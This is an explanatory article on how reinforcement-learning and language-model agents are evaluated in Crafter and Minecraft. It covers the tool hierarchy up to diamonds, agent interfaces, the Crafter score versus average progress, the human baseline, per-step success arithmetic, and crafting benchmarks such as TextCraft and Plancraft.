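# Evaluating language-model agents in Crafter and Minecraft: what progress through a tool hierarchy measures

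## What are Crafter and Minecraft, and how does an agent play them?

Crafter and Minecraft are survival games. The player starts with nothing in an unfamiliar landscape, gathers materials, makes tools from them and tries to stay alive. Minecraft, which Mojang released in 2011, is the best-selling video game of all time. Crafter is a much smaller, two-dimensional game. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presented it as an environment for AI research that simplifies Minecraft's rules so that experiments run quickly.

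Both games have a tool hierarchy, in which the player needs each tool to obtain the material for the next. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamond. Here, an agent is any program that repeatedly receives information about the state of the game and chooses what to do next. Researchers score agents by how far up the hierarchy they get, how often they get there, and how fast.

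### Crafter

Each game of Crafter, called an episode, takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells viewed from above. The player sees an area nine cells wide and seven high, centered on their position. A panel below the map shows the player's condition and inventory. The terrain consists of grassland, forest, lakes, and mountains with caves, ores and lava.

The player has levels of health, food, water and rest, and the last three fall over time. The player restores food by eating cows or home-grown plants, water by drinking from lakes, and rest by sleeping. If any of these three levels reaches zero, health drains. Zombies attack on the grassland, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. At night the view shrinks and fills with noise while more zombies appear, so the player should find a cave or build a shelter before sleeping. The episode ends when health runs out or after 10,000 environment steps,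 each consisting of one action by the agent and the game's response.

The player has 17 possible actions. It can do nothing, sleep, move in four directions, or use a "do" action on whatever is directly in front of it. The "do" action can chop a tree, drink from a lake or hit a zombie. Four further actions place a stone, a table, a furnace or a sapling, and six make a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron. An action has no effect if the player lacks the materials for it.

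Crafter keeps a list of 22 achievements, events that count once per episode however often the player repeats them:

| Kind | Achievements |
|---|---|
| Collecting | wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, sapling, drink |
| Placing | table, furnace, stone, plant |
| Making | wood, stone and iron pickaxe; wood, stone and iron sword |
| Eating | cow, plant |
| Fighting | defeat a zombie, defeat a skeleton |
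| Resting | wake up after sleep |

To get a diamond, the player first collects wood from a tree by hand and uses some of it to build a table. Near the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from more wood and uses it to mine stone and coal. A stone pickaxe, made near a table from wood and stone, "enables the agent to collect iron" (*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, 2026). The player also builds a furnace out of stone. With a table and furnace both nearby, the player makes an iron pickaxe from wood, coal and iron, and uses it to mine the diamond.

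*SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that tests language models on several games, counts seven levels in this tree, from the first wood to the diamond. Only ten of the 22 achievements lie on that path. The other twelve involve food, water, sleep, fighting, farming, placing stone, and making swords, which aren't needed for any later step. An agent can therefore unlock many achievements without getting close to a diamond.

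### Minecraft

Minecraft's world is three-dimensional and made of cubes of earth, stone, wood, ore, water and lava, nearly all of which the player can remove and place elsewhere. It extends almost without limit horizontally and has a floor of unbreakable rock. The player usually sees it through the character's eyes. The game has no fixed storyline and no reward to maximise (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *MineDojo*). Research on the tool hierarchy uses survival mode, in which the player has to eat, monsters appear in the dark, and a player who dies normally drops everything they carry.

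Time in Minecraft advances in game ticks, each a twentieth of a second. An hour of play is 72,000 ticks, and a full day and night lasts 20 minutes, or 24,000 ticks.

Players make things by crafting, that is, by combining items according to fixed recipes. They can craft the simplest items anywhere and the rest only at a crafting table. The chain from bare hands to a diamond runs as follows:

| Item | What it takes |
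|---|---|
| Log | A tree and bare hands |
| Planks | Logs; one log gives four planks |
| Sticks | Two planks |
| Crafting table | Four planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | Three planks and two sticks, at the table |
| Cobblestone | Stone and a wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | Three cobblestones and two sticks, at the table |
| Furnace | Eight cobblestones, at the table |
| Raw iron (iron ore in older versions) | Iron ore underground and a stone pickaxe |
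| Iron ingot | Raw iron, a furnace and fuel |
| Iron pickaxe | Three ingots and two sticks, at the table |
| Diamond | Diamond ore deep underground and an iron pickaxe |

A plan with the steps in the right order can still fail if it gets the quantities wrong. In an example from *BAR* (2025), a language model sets out to make a wooden pickaxe from two logs. The logs give eight planks, and the sticks and crafting table use six. That leaves two, one fewer than the pickaxe needs, so the agent has to go back for a third log. Further up the tool hierarchy, *Optimus-2* (2025) plans for at least eleven cobblestones, enough for both the stone pickaxe and the furnace, and three pieces of iron ore. A plan can also fail by using the wrong tool. A question-and-answer set in *OmniJARVIS* (2024) explains that neither a stone nor a golden pickaxe will yield a diamond.

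Resources also differ in where they are found. Trees are in plain view, but iron ore and diamond are underground, and nothing on the surface shows where to dig for them. *VistaWise* (2025) describes diamond as the rarest mineral in its environment and places it deep underground. Players look for it near the bottom of the world, where lava and enemies are common, according to *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022).

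The two chains are similar. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) counts eleven item types that a player needs before the first diamond in Minecraft and nine in Crafter. Crafter leaves out planks, sticks and smelting, and adds coal as a required ingredient, whereas a Minecraft furnace can also burn wood. Tables and furnaces in Crafter stay where the player puts them, but a Minecraft player can pick them up and carry them.

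Minecraft also continues well past the diamond. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe, which can mine obsidian, a rock that forms where lava meets water. The player uses obsidian to build a portal to the Nether, a second world full of lava and hostile creatures. There the player searches for a fortress and kills monsters called blazes for their rods, which grind into blaze powder. The powder combines with an ender pearl, dropped by creatures called Endermen, to make an Eye of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure that contains another portal. Placing twelve eyes in that portal's frame opens the way to the End, where the Ender Dragon lives. Crystals on top of ten pillars heal the dragon until the player destroys them. Killing the dragon is the customary end of the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh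 and Raileanu, 2026) divides the whole route into thirteen dependent steps.

Researchers choose their own milestones, or scored steps, along this route. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 22, from the first log to an active End portal, with the diamond eleventh. Crafter also has 22 achievements, but this is a coincidence. *EviCraft* allows for milestones being reached out of order, since a player may find a later item in a village chest and skip the steps before it.

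### Two kinds of agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. Its policy, usually a neural network, takes in an observation and outputs an action. At first the actions are close to random. When they lead to a reward, training adjusts the network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also subtracts 0.1 for each point of health lost and adds 0.1 for each point regained. The agent isn't told that it needs wood to make a table, so it has to discover this by chance and then learn to repeat it. Hafner's standard protocol allows one million environment steps for learning.

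A language-model agent uses a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, usually including text about games, and most such agents play without further training. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) describes the usual loop for Crafter. The agent receives the current observation and adds it to a record of earlier observations and actions. The language model takes the resulting prompt and outputs the next action in words. The game then advances one step, and the loop repeats.

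The software that runs this loop is called the harness. It supplies the model with observations, memory, tools and prompts, and carries out the model's choices. Harnesses differ a great deal. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) uses one that prompts the model with nine questions at every step of Crafter, starting with which objects are in view and ending with the best action the player can take now. A score reflects the performance of the model and the harness together.

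The two kinds of agent overlap somewhat. Baker and colleagues first trained a network to imitate people playing Minecraft in online videos and then applied reinforcement learning, so their agent had already learned from human players when it began trial and error.

### Three interfaces

An interface determines what the agent receives from the game and what it can send back. Three interfaces are common, and they differ greatly in how they split the work between the agent and the software.

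An agent can play from the pixels on the screen, pressing keys and moving the mouse as a person does. Baker and colleagues' agent plays Minecraft this way at 20 actions a second, one per tick, and crafts by dragging items into the slots of a menu. Getting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the agent is already facing the tree. An untrained agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts. Crafter's original interface also gives the agent pixels, but the agent chooses from 17 actions, and a single "do" collects the wood.

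In the **text with primitive actions** setup, software describes the picture in words, and the model still picks one of the 17 basic actions at every step. Wu and colleagues' program identifies the objects in view by comparing each part of the Crafter screen with the game's known images, then lists the nearest object of each kind with its distance and direction. In an example from *From Laws to Motivation* (2024), the list includes a tree five steps to the north-east, a table one step to the east and a zombie two steps to the south-east, followed by the object the player is facing, the player's condition ("health: 2/9") and the inventory. *SmartPlay* supplies a text wrapper for Crafter, which a later benchmark of language models in games adopted, according to BALROG's *Crafter* page. The agent no longer has to recognise objects in a picture, but it has to work out a map from the descriptions,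 which leave out a second tree or lake because they name only the nearest of each kind.

Language models usually play Minecraft by writing **programs that call semantic tools**. Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library, lets a program control a character in the game and read its position, health, inventory and surroundings. In the setup Faldor and colleagues describe, the model writes a short program, for instance to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The character carries it out, and the model receives text reporting what the character found or the error it hit. Each program is one decision by the model, and the median program in their run lasted 33.5 seconds, or about 670 ticks.

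Many harnesses also provide semantic tools, single calls that carry out a whole routine, such as finding, walking to and mining a named block. The crafting tool in Yi and colleagues' harness looks for a crafting table within 32 blocks and, if there is none, places one in a free spot. Some tools also read hidden game state, such as ore behind rock that a player could not see from their position.

So an agent may need sixty decisions to collect a log, or only one, or it may collect several logs with a single decision. Time is also harder to compare, because a keyboard-and-mouse action takes one tick, while a program does not correspond to a single tick. Designers who use programs also have to decide whether the game continues while the model generates its output. The game continued in Faldor and colleagues' run, whereas Yi and colleagues pause it between tool calls.

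### Why researchers use these games

Part of Crafter's appeal is that it generates a new map for every episode, so memorising a route doesn't help. Hafner contrasts it with the Atari games long used as the standard test in reinforcement learning, which are so nearly deterministic that an agent can more or less memorise a winning sequence of moves. Crafter and Minecraft both build their worlds from a seed, a number that produces the same world every time someone enters it. Researchers can therefore test agents in varied worlds and still compare them fairly. Yi and colleagues, for example, start every model in the same ten worlds, from seeds 100 to 109.

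Crafter and Minecraft also appeal to researchers because their tasks involve chains of dependent steps. An agent that lacks one item can't do anything that requires it, and the benefit of an action may come much later. A sapling in Crafter, for example, bears fruit many hundreds of steps after planting. Because its view is narrow, an agent that has wandered off also has to remember where the lake was and which parts of the mountain it has already searched.

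Finally, scoring takes very little effort. The game records whether a player holds a diamond, for example, and a few lines of code can check this. Fan and colleagues distinguish such tasks, which include climbing what they call the tech tree, from creative tasks such as building a haunted house, where a person or a trained model has to judge the result.

Minecraft is richer than Crafter but harder to work with. It runs slowly, and Park and colleagues add that when an agent fails there, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in its perception, steering, navigation or planning. Crafter is a small Python program that anyone can inspect and change. Park and colleagues use Craftax-Classic, an even faster version with closely matched rules and the same 22 achievements. They accept that only further experiments can show whether a method that works in Crafter also works in Minecraft.

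## How are achievements turned into a score, and why do the scores disagree?

Each Crafter episode produces a list of the achievements the player unlocked. Researchers combine the lists from many episodes into a single score, usually a percentage. They use several methods, which give very different scores. DreamerV2, a reinforcement-learning agent that Hafner tested for the original Crafter paper, scores 10% by one method and 36% by another.

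### Success rate, progress and return

All the scoring methods start from the same lists of achievements. The success rate for an achievement is the share of episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. An agent that collects wood in 90 out of 100 episodes has a 90% success rate for that achievement.

The simplest summary is the plain average of the 22 success rates. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests language models on six games, calls this average progress. It computes the share of the 22 achievements that the agent unlocked in each episode, then averages the shares. An agent that unlocks 11 achievements in one episode and 5 in the next scores 36%. Averaging the 22 success rates gives the same number.

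Reinforcement-learning papers often report the episode return, the total reward an agent collects in an episode. In Crafter, each achievement adds 1 to the return, each health point lost subtracts 0.1, and each health point regained adds 0.1. The player starts with the maximum of nine health points, so health can only lower the return overall, and by no more than 0.9. Rounding the return up therefore gives the number of achievements, so an agent with a return of 8.4 unlocked nine.

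Park and colleagues divide the return by 22 to make it a percentage, and readers can easily mistake this third figure for the other two. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) use it in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* when they report that their agent's 67.42% exceeds "human performance of 65.0%". The human figure is Hafner's average return of 14.3 divided by 22. The same players score 50.5% on Hafner's own measure, the Crafter score. The instructions on Crafter's official page are to report success rates and the Crafter score instead of the reward, but many papers report the reward as well.

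### The Crafter score

The Crafter score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates:

S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i in percent, from 0 to 100. The calculation adds 1 to each rate, takes the natural logarithm, averages the 22 results, then exponentiates the average and subtracts 1. An agent with 100% on every achievement scores 100. An ordinary geometric mean, the 22nd root of the product of the rates, would be zero for any agent that never unlocked one of the achievements, and adding 1 to each rate avoids this.

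The logarithm gives extra weight to rare achievements. If an agent that has never found a diamond begins to find one in 1% of episodes, the diamond's term in the sum rises from ln 1, which is zero, to ln 2, or 0.693. If the agent instead improves its success rate at collecting wood from 90% to 95%, the sum rises by ln(96/91), or 0.053. The diamond improvement adds about 13 times as much to the sum, although it affects only one episode in a hundred, compared with five for wood. An achievement with a 9% success rate already contributes half as much to the sum as it would at 100%.

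The rates must be in percent for this to work. With fractions between 0 and 1, the same formula would give 0.010 for the diamonds and 0.026 for the wood, which reverses the weighting.

The number of points an agent gains by improving on one achievement also depends on its success rates on the others, because the score multiplies the terms for each achievement together. Going from never finding diamonds to finding them in 1% of episodes raises a score of 10 to about 10.4, and a score of 50 to about 51.6.

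Hafner chose this design because the achievements differ greatly in difficulty. In his view, an agent that starts to find even a few diamonds has made real progress, while one that already collects wood in most episodes gains little by doing so slightly more often. In the return, a percentage point counts the same for diamonds as for wood. With the logarithm, researchers also don't have to rank the achievements by difficulty in advance, because an achievement counts as hard when the agent rarely manages it.

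That makes difficulty depend on the agent as much as on the game. An agent that has never drunk from a lake raises its score as much by drinking in 1% of episodes as it would by finding diamonds in 1%. Whether rare successes deserve so much weight depends on the purpose of the test. A first diamond gives an agent in training something to learn from, but one success in a hundred is close to a failure for a finished agent that someone wants to rely on.

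Hafner cautions that agents train on the reward and so optimise the Crafter score only indirectly, which can change their ranking. An agent with limited capacity may earn the most reward by mastering the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones, but this strategy raises the geometric mean only slowly.

### One agent, two percentages

Hafner published the success rate for every achievement, so we can calculate the plain average and compare it with the Crafter score. Rainbow, PPO and DreamerV2 are reinforcement-learning algorithms. The RND algorithm seeks out unfamiliar situations and receives no reward from the game.

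| Player | Average success rate | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| RND | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Rainbow | 23.5% | 4.3% |
| PPO | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| DreamerV2 | 35.6% | 10.0% |
| Human experts | 63.2% | 50.5% |

The average is higher than the Crafter score in every row. When both come from the same episodes, the average can't be lower, and the two are equal only if all 22 success rates are equal. The gap widens as an agent's success rates become more uneven.

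DreamerV2's success rates vary widely across achievements. Six achievements each occur in at least 80% of episodes and together supply two thirds of its average: collecting wood, drinking, waking up after sleep, picking up a sapling, planting it and placing a table. DreamerV2 never collects iron or a diamond, and never makes an iron pickaxe or an iron sword. These four zeros affect the average only by adding nothing to it, but they sharply lower the Crafter score.

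The human record shows the same effect from the other side. The experts made an iron pickaxe in 26% of episodes and an iron sword in 22%, and collected a diamond in 12%. Together these three achievements add less than three points to the human average. If all three rates were zero, though, the Crafter score calculated from the human table would fall from 52 to 34. (The table gives 52 instead of the published 50.5 because Hafner splits the human episodes into five groups, scores each group and averages the results. He does the same with separate training runs of the artificial agents.)

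The two measures even rank the agents differently. Rainbow is ahead of PPO on the average and on return (5.0 against 4.2), but slightly behind on the Crafter score. Rainbow defeats zombies and plants saplings far more often, while PPO makes more wooden tools and occasionally collects coal and places a furnace. The differences are small, and returns vary more than this between training runs, but the differences match Hafner's caveat. Random actions also have a higher average than RND, mainly because they make the player fall asleep and wake up in 93.6% of episodes, and that one achievement makes up two fifths of their total.

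The choice of measure can decide whether an agent outperforms humans. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) lists success rates for a large version of DreamerV3, DreamerV2's successor, after ten million training steps. The agent's success rates average 74.2%, above the human 63.2%, but it never made an iron tool, and its Crafter score is 39.6%, below the human 50.5%.

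Language models show a similar gap. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures from 1,600 episodes per agent, with each episode capped at 160 actions. Anthropic's Opus-5, playing alone, has progress of 28.4% and a Crafter score of 6.71%. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, have almost equal progress, at 25.2% and 25.1%, but their Crafter scores are 6.07% and 5.10%. They unlock nearly the same number of achievements per episode, but GPT-5.6-sol's successes are spread more evenly over the list.

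Comparing a language model's progress with a reinforcement-learning agent's Crafter score therefore overrates the language model. GPT-4o's progress in the first BALROG results was 33.1%, slightly below DreamerV2's 35.6% on the same measure but more than three times DreamerV2's Crafter score of 10.0%.

### Training episodes and test episodes

Even two Crafter scores may not measure the same thing, because researchers count different episodes. Under Hafner's protocol, an agent's success rates cover every episode it plays during its one million steps of learning, so the score depends on how quickly the agent learns as well as how well it plays in the end. For example, an agent that first places a table halfway through its episodes, and does so in every episode afterwards, has a success rate of 50% for that achievement.

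DreamerV2, for example, unlocks an average of 7.8 achievements per episode over the whole of training. Its return, which Hafner calculates only from the last 100,000 steps, averages 9.0, so by that stage it must be unlocking at least nine per episode on average. If the agent dies sooner early in training, that period also contains more episodes, so its early failures make up a larger share of the episodes than of the million steps.

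Other researchers test the agent after training. Burchi and Timofte train their agent for ten million steps, evaluate it over 256 episodes, and compare the result with Hafner's human figure. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a finished agent plays, but the result doesn't belong in the same ranking as scores from Hafner's protocol.

Separate test episodes don't always change the result much. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested agents with a budget of one million steps. In the standard game, one PPO agent scored 10.4% in training and 10.3% in evaluation, and another scored 11.4% in training and 11.6% in evaluation. Crafter builds a new world for every episode, so agents already play on unseen maps during training. A baseline's score also depends heavily on its settings. Stanić and colleagues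 more than doubled PPO's score from Hafner's 4.6% by tuning the training procedure, with the same network design.

A language model with fixed weights has no training episodes in Crafter, so its success rates come only from test episodes and are not lowered by early episodes in which an agent is still learning. Crafter's official page separates such agents from the others. It lists Wu and colleagues' SPRING with the human experts in a category for external knowledge, and gives both zero steps of interaction.

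Because language models are slow and expensive to run, researchers often test them on very few episodes. Paglieri and colleagues use ten in Crafter, and *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) uses 20. Samples this small affect the two measures differently. If an agent unlocks an achievement in 1% of episodes, its recorded success rate in a ten-episode test will be zero about nine times out of ten, and 10% or more otherwise. These errors cancel out over many tests, so progress is right on average.

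The Crafter score is biased in short tests because it uses a logarithm, so a measured success rate of 10% adds less than ten times as much as a rate of 1%. If an agent collects a diamond in 1% of episodes, that achievement should add 0.69 to the sum of logarithms, but in tests of ten episodes it adds only about 0.23 on average. Short tests therefore tend to understate the Crafter score of an agent with rare successes, although any single test in which the agent happens to collect a diamond will overstate it. With ten episodes, progress is the safer figure to report.

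### What the human baseline measures

Many papers use Hafner's 50.5% as the level of human performance. That score comes from five people, whom Hafner calls experts. They received the game's instructions, practised for several hours and then recorded 100 episodes in total. The player unlocked all 22 achievements in five of those episodes, so at least one of these players can complete the list.

Some of the success rates are nevertheless strangely low. The players collected a sapling in 67% of episodes but planted one in only 24%. In 43 of the 100 episodes, a player had a sapling and never planted it, although planting takes a single action on a patch of grass. An agent acting at random plants one in 44.6% of episodes, but the players had hours of practice, so their lower rate doesn't mean they were worse at planting.

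Swords show the same pattern. The players placed a table and made a wooden pickaxe in all 100 episodes, and a wooden sword requires only a little more wood and one more action. They made a wooden sword in 45% of episodes and the better stone sword in 78%. They seem to have often skipped the wooden sword because they had no use for it.

These omissions lowered the players' scores, although the players had the skills to avoid them. If they had planted a sapling in every episode in which they collected one, and had made a wooden sword in every episode, their average success rate would have risen from 63% to 68%, and the Crafter score calculated from the table would have risen from 52% to about 56%.

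Other low rates are harder to interpret. Eating a home-grown plant, at 8%, takes patience and a defence against monsters as well as the decision to plant. Only 12 of the 26 episodes with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. A player who makes that pickaxe presumably wants a diamond, so the rate probably reflects more how hard diamonds are to find. We can't tell from the table alone whether players were unable to do something or didn't bother, so 50.5% is best read as a lower limit on what practised people can achieve.

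Artificial agents have more reason than human players to work through the list of achievements. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward for making a wooden sword whether or not the sword is useful. The BALROG prompt lists all 22 achievements, with an instruction to complete them all. An agent may therefore exceed the human score partly by being more thorough about small tasks.

Researchers can find out what a player can do by asking for each achievement separately. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* tests its language-model agent this way. The agent gets an explicit instruction for one task and ten attempts at it, and the task counts as learned if at least half of them succeed. A second test measures how many achievements the agent unlocks in ordinary play, without instructions. Hafner's human data correspond only to this second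 kind of test.

### Depth and breadth

Progress and the Crafter score both measure breadth, the range of different things an agent does. A depth score records the furthest point it reaches in the tool hierarchy. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, report depth alongside the Crafter score. They divide the achievements into eight levels, with the diamond at the eighth, and take the deepest one that the agent unlocks. (*SmartPlay* counts seven levels, so depth figures from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.)

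The agent learns by reinforcement while following goals that a language model helped to generate. After five million steps it reaches depth 8, the same as the human experts, but its Crafter score is 33.8% and theirs is 50.5%. After ten million steps, the full agent and two versions with parts removed or simplified all reach depth 8, with Crafter scores ranging from 38.5% to 43.9%. The depth score cannot rise any further once an agent has found a diamond, so it does not reflect later improvement.

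Because a single success is enough, depth also depends heavily on the number of episodes, and a depth score is hard to interpret without that number. An agent that finds a diamond in 1% of episodes has about a 10% chance of reaching full depth in a test of ten episodes, and a 63% chance in a test of a hundred.

Breadth scores have the opposite weakness. An agent that went straight for the diamond and got it in every episode, unlocking only the ten achievements on that path, would have progress of 45% but a Crafter score of only 7.1%. DreamerV2 has a higher Crafter score, although it never collected iron. The formula gives extra credit for achievements an agent rarely manages, but none for their position in the hierarchy, so zeros on the other twelve achievements, including those for food, water, sleep and fighting, would keep the agent's score low even though it always gets the diamond.

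An agent can also get a respectable result without entering the tool hierarchy. An agent that drinks, sleeps, eats a cow, kills a zombie, and collects, plants and eats a sapling would unlock seven achievements and have progress of 32% without collecting any wood.

In Minecraft, breadth usually means the number of distinct items a player has obtained. A player can make doors, fences, boats, chests and bowls from wood alone, so this number can grow for a long time without any better tool. A depth score, such as the furthest of Yi and colleagues' 22 milestones that an agent reaches, ignores these extra items. However, it can overstate an agent's ability if the agent finds an advanced item in a village chest.

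The success rates along the route to the diamond show both how far an agent gets and how often. All the human episodes include wood, a table, a wooden pickaxe and stone. The human rate then falls to 78% for the stone pickaxe, 53% for iron, 26% for the iron pickaxe and 12% for the diamond. DreamerV2 makes a wooden pickaxe in 59.6% of its training episodes and collects stone in 42.7%. It makes a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%, even though it had already used a table in the episodes where it collected stone.

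## Which abilities does each step of the tool hierarchy call on?

DreamerV2 almost never gets past collecting stone, whereas the human success rate declines gradually all the way to the diamond. The rates alone don't explain either pattern, because getting a diamond takes several different abilities and a player who lacks any one of them will fail.

The player has to know the recipes, including the quantities, and tackle the subgoals in a workable order. They have to find the materials, then control the character well enough to reach and mine them. Meanwhile they have to stay alive, and to remember both their plan and the places they have been, such as where they left the table. The mix changes on the way up:

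| Step | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Wood | Recognise a tree, walk to it and face it; in Minecraft, keep attacking it |
| Table and wooden pickaxe | Know both recipes and collect enough wood for both |
| Stone pickaxe and furnace | Keep some wood in reserve; find the table again, carry it or build another |
| Iron | Search caves or dig for an uncommon material, with enemies nearby |
| Iron pickaxe | Bring all the ingredients together at a table and furnace |
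| Diamond | Search for a still rarer material, often near lava, without dying or getting lost |

Knowing the recipes and the order to follow them in matters most in the lower half of the tool hierarchy, while searching and survival matter most in the upper half. The abilities needed also depend on the interface. If it provides semantic tools that do the searching and mining, the language model needs to know little more than the recipes and their order.

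### The arithmetic of a chain

The chance of getting a diamond is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the player has completed the steps before it:

P(diamond) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(diamond | all earlier steps)

In Hafner's human episodes, players made a stone pickaxe 78% of the time. They collected iron in 68% of those episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 49% of the episodes with iron, and found a diamond in 46% of the episodes with an iron pickaxe. Multiplying these rates gives the 12% success rate for diamonds. Human failures are spread over these four steps, but DreamerV2 fails mostly at making a stone pickaxe. It collects stone in 72% of the episodes in which it has a wooden pickaxe, then makes a stone pickaxe in only about one in 200 of the episodes with stone.

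The same low final success rate can result from one hard step or from occasional failures at every step. An agent that finds a diamond in 10% of runs may succeed at nine steps every time and at the tenth only 10% of the time, or it may succeed at each of the ten steps about 79% of the time.

Small improvements in an agent's success rate at every step make it much more likely to finish the whole sequence. The table shows how often an agent would get through three, six or ten steps if its success rate were the same at each.

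| Success rate per step | Reaches step 3 | Reaches step 6 | Reaches step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% adds less than three percentage points to the final rate, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. Suppose a researcher gives each new version of an agent ten runs and counts only diamonds. At 50% per step, the agent will almost certainly find none, and at 70% it still has a three-in-four chance of finding none. At 90%, it finds three or four on average. The agent has only become more reliable at things it could already do, but the diamond counts make it look as if it has acquired a new ability. Milestone rates show the earlier progress, because the rate for step 3 rises from 12.5% to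 34% between 50% and 70% per step, when diamonds are still unlikely.

The formula holds even when the steps affect one another, because each rate is conditional on the steps before it. A step's rate therefore isn't a fixed property of the agent. An agent that reaches the iron with little health or time left is less likely to complete the next step than one that arrives early and unhurt. The rate also depends on how many attempts the agent gets, and death usually prevents further attempts. If a single attempt works half the time and the agent has time for four independent attempts, its success rate for the step is 94%.

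Conditional rates also become less certain higher in the hierarchy, since fewer runs reach those steps. The human rate for the last step is based on 26 episodes. One remedy is to test a stage separately, as Yi and colleagues do for parts of the Minecraft route. Other researchers have built tests that remove most of the game and require only one or two of the abilities.

### Crafting with everything to hand

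*ADaPT* (2023) introduced TextCraft, a text game that keeps Minecraft's crafting recipes but has no terrain. The agent receives a target item and a list of crafting commands, including up to ten that it doesn't need. It can fetch any raw material with a "get" command, so it never has to search, walk or fight. The difficulty is in working backwards from the target through the recipes. In an example from *Multi²* (2026), a beehive requires honeycomb and planks, which may need to be crafted first.

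*AgentGym-RL* (2025) groups TextCraft tasks by depth, the number of layers of recipes beneath the target:

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 88% | 64% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 84% | 33% |

Success falls with depth, as expected from the chain arithmetic, but the apparent collapse at depth 4 is weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with a test of 100 tasks with only three at that depth, so Gemini's 33% would be a single success. At depth 3, six models of very different strength all score 84%, or 21 tasks out of 25. All six may be failing the same four tasks, perhaps for a reason unrelated to depth.

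Many failures in TextCraft come from unreliability. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared models' success rates on one attempt at each task with their best of fifteen, without using their built-in reasoning modes. GPT-5.1 rose from 69% to 89%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 43% to 73%. GPT-5.1 can therefore solve many of the tasks it fails on a given attempt, although it failed about one task in nine on all fifteen attempts.

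*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) recreates Minecraft's crafting screen, where the agent must move the right items into the right squares of a three-by-three grid. To make a green bed, for example, the agent smelts a cactus into green dye, then puts the dye and a white bed into the grid. The inventory also contains 4, 8 or 16 distracting items, and the agent has at most 30 steps. In 17% of the tasks, an essential material is missing and the agent should declare the task impossible.

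Plancraft can separate knowing the recipes from using them, because an optional search command returns the correct recipe for any item. Llama 3.3 70B completed 26% of the solvable tasks without the command and 67% with it. Much of its difficulty therefore came from not knowing the exact recipes. Even with the command, it completed only 31% of the hard tasks, compared with 91% of the easy ones, so combining several recipes remained difficult.

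The agent can also receive the inventory as a picture. Gemma 3 27B completed 12% of tasks from text and none from images, and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B completed 1% from images. These models could identify objects and their rough positions but could not match them to exact squares. An agent with a sound plan can therefore fail to craft an item because it misreads the image.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, later tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet families on Plancraft, also with a recipe search. Working alone, the models completed an average of 57% of the tasks. Splitting the work among several agents with the same total budget reduced this to between 17% and 35%. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into the grid and crafting. A team assigned separate agents to the recipe,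 the inventory and the crafting, and used up its budget on messages about a job that one agent could have done.

The recipes needed to reach a diamond are only two or three layers deep, and strong models from 2025 solve most TextCraft tasks of about that depth when given the recipes. So if an agent built on a current model rarely gets beyond iron in the full game, it is probably not failing to work out the order of the recipes. It may be getting quantities wrong or failing at something TextCraft leaves out.

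### Short tasks with keyboard and mouse

*MCU* (2023) presents a large collection of short Minecraft tasks, sorted into 11 categories and 41 subcategories. It calls the tasks atomic because each is meant to isolate a particular ability. A tester can vary the conditions, for instance by having the agent mine stone in the rain, or combine tasks, such as mining a log and then crafting sticks.

Later work often uses more than 800 tasks, which *GROW* (2026) describes in three groups. In embodied tasks, the agent walks to a block and mines or chops it. In graphical user interface (GUI) tasks, it makes an item in the menu of a crafting table or furnace. In combat tasks, it tracks and kills a moving creature. *GROW*'s agent sees only the first-person picture and acts through the keyboard and mouse.

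*Game-TARS* (2025) presents an agent trained on many games that succeeded in 72% of embodied tasks, 66% of combat tasks and 55% of GUI tasks. The GUI tasks, which test crafting, were the hardest for it, even though they involve no danger or search. They require dragging items into the right slots, a separate skill that an agent doesn't need if it crafts through a semantic tool. *GameWAM* (2026) reports that its agent had the highest average success rate of those compared on these tasks and used substantially fewer steps per success, particularly on embodied and GUI tasks.

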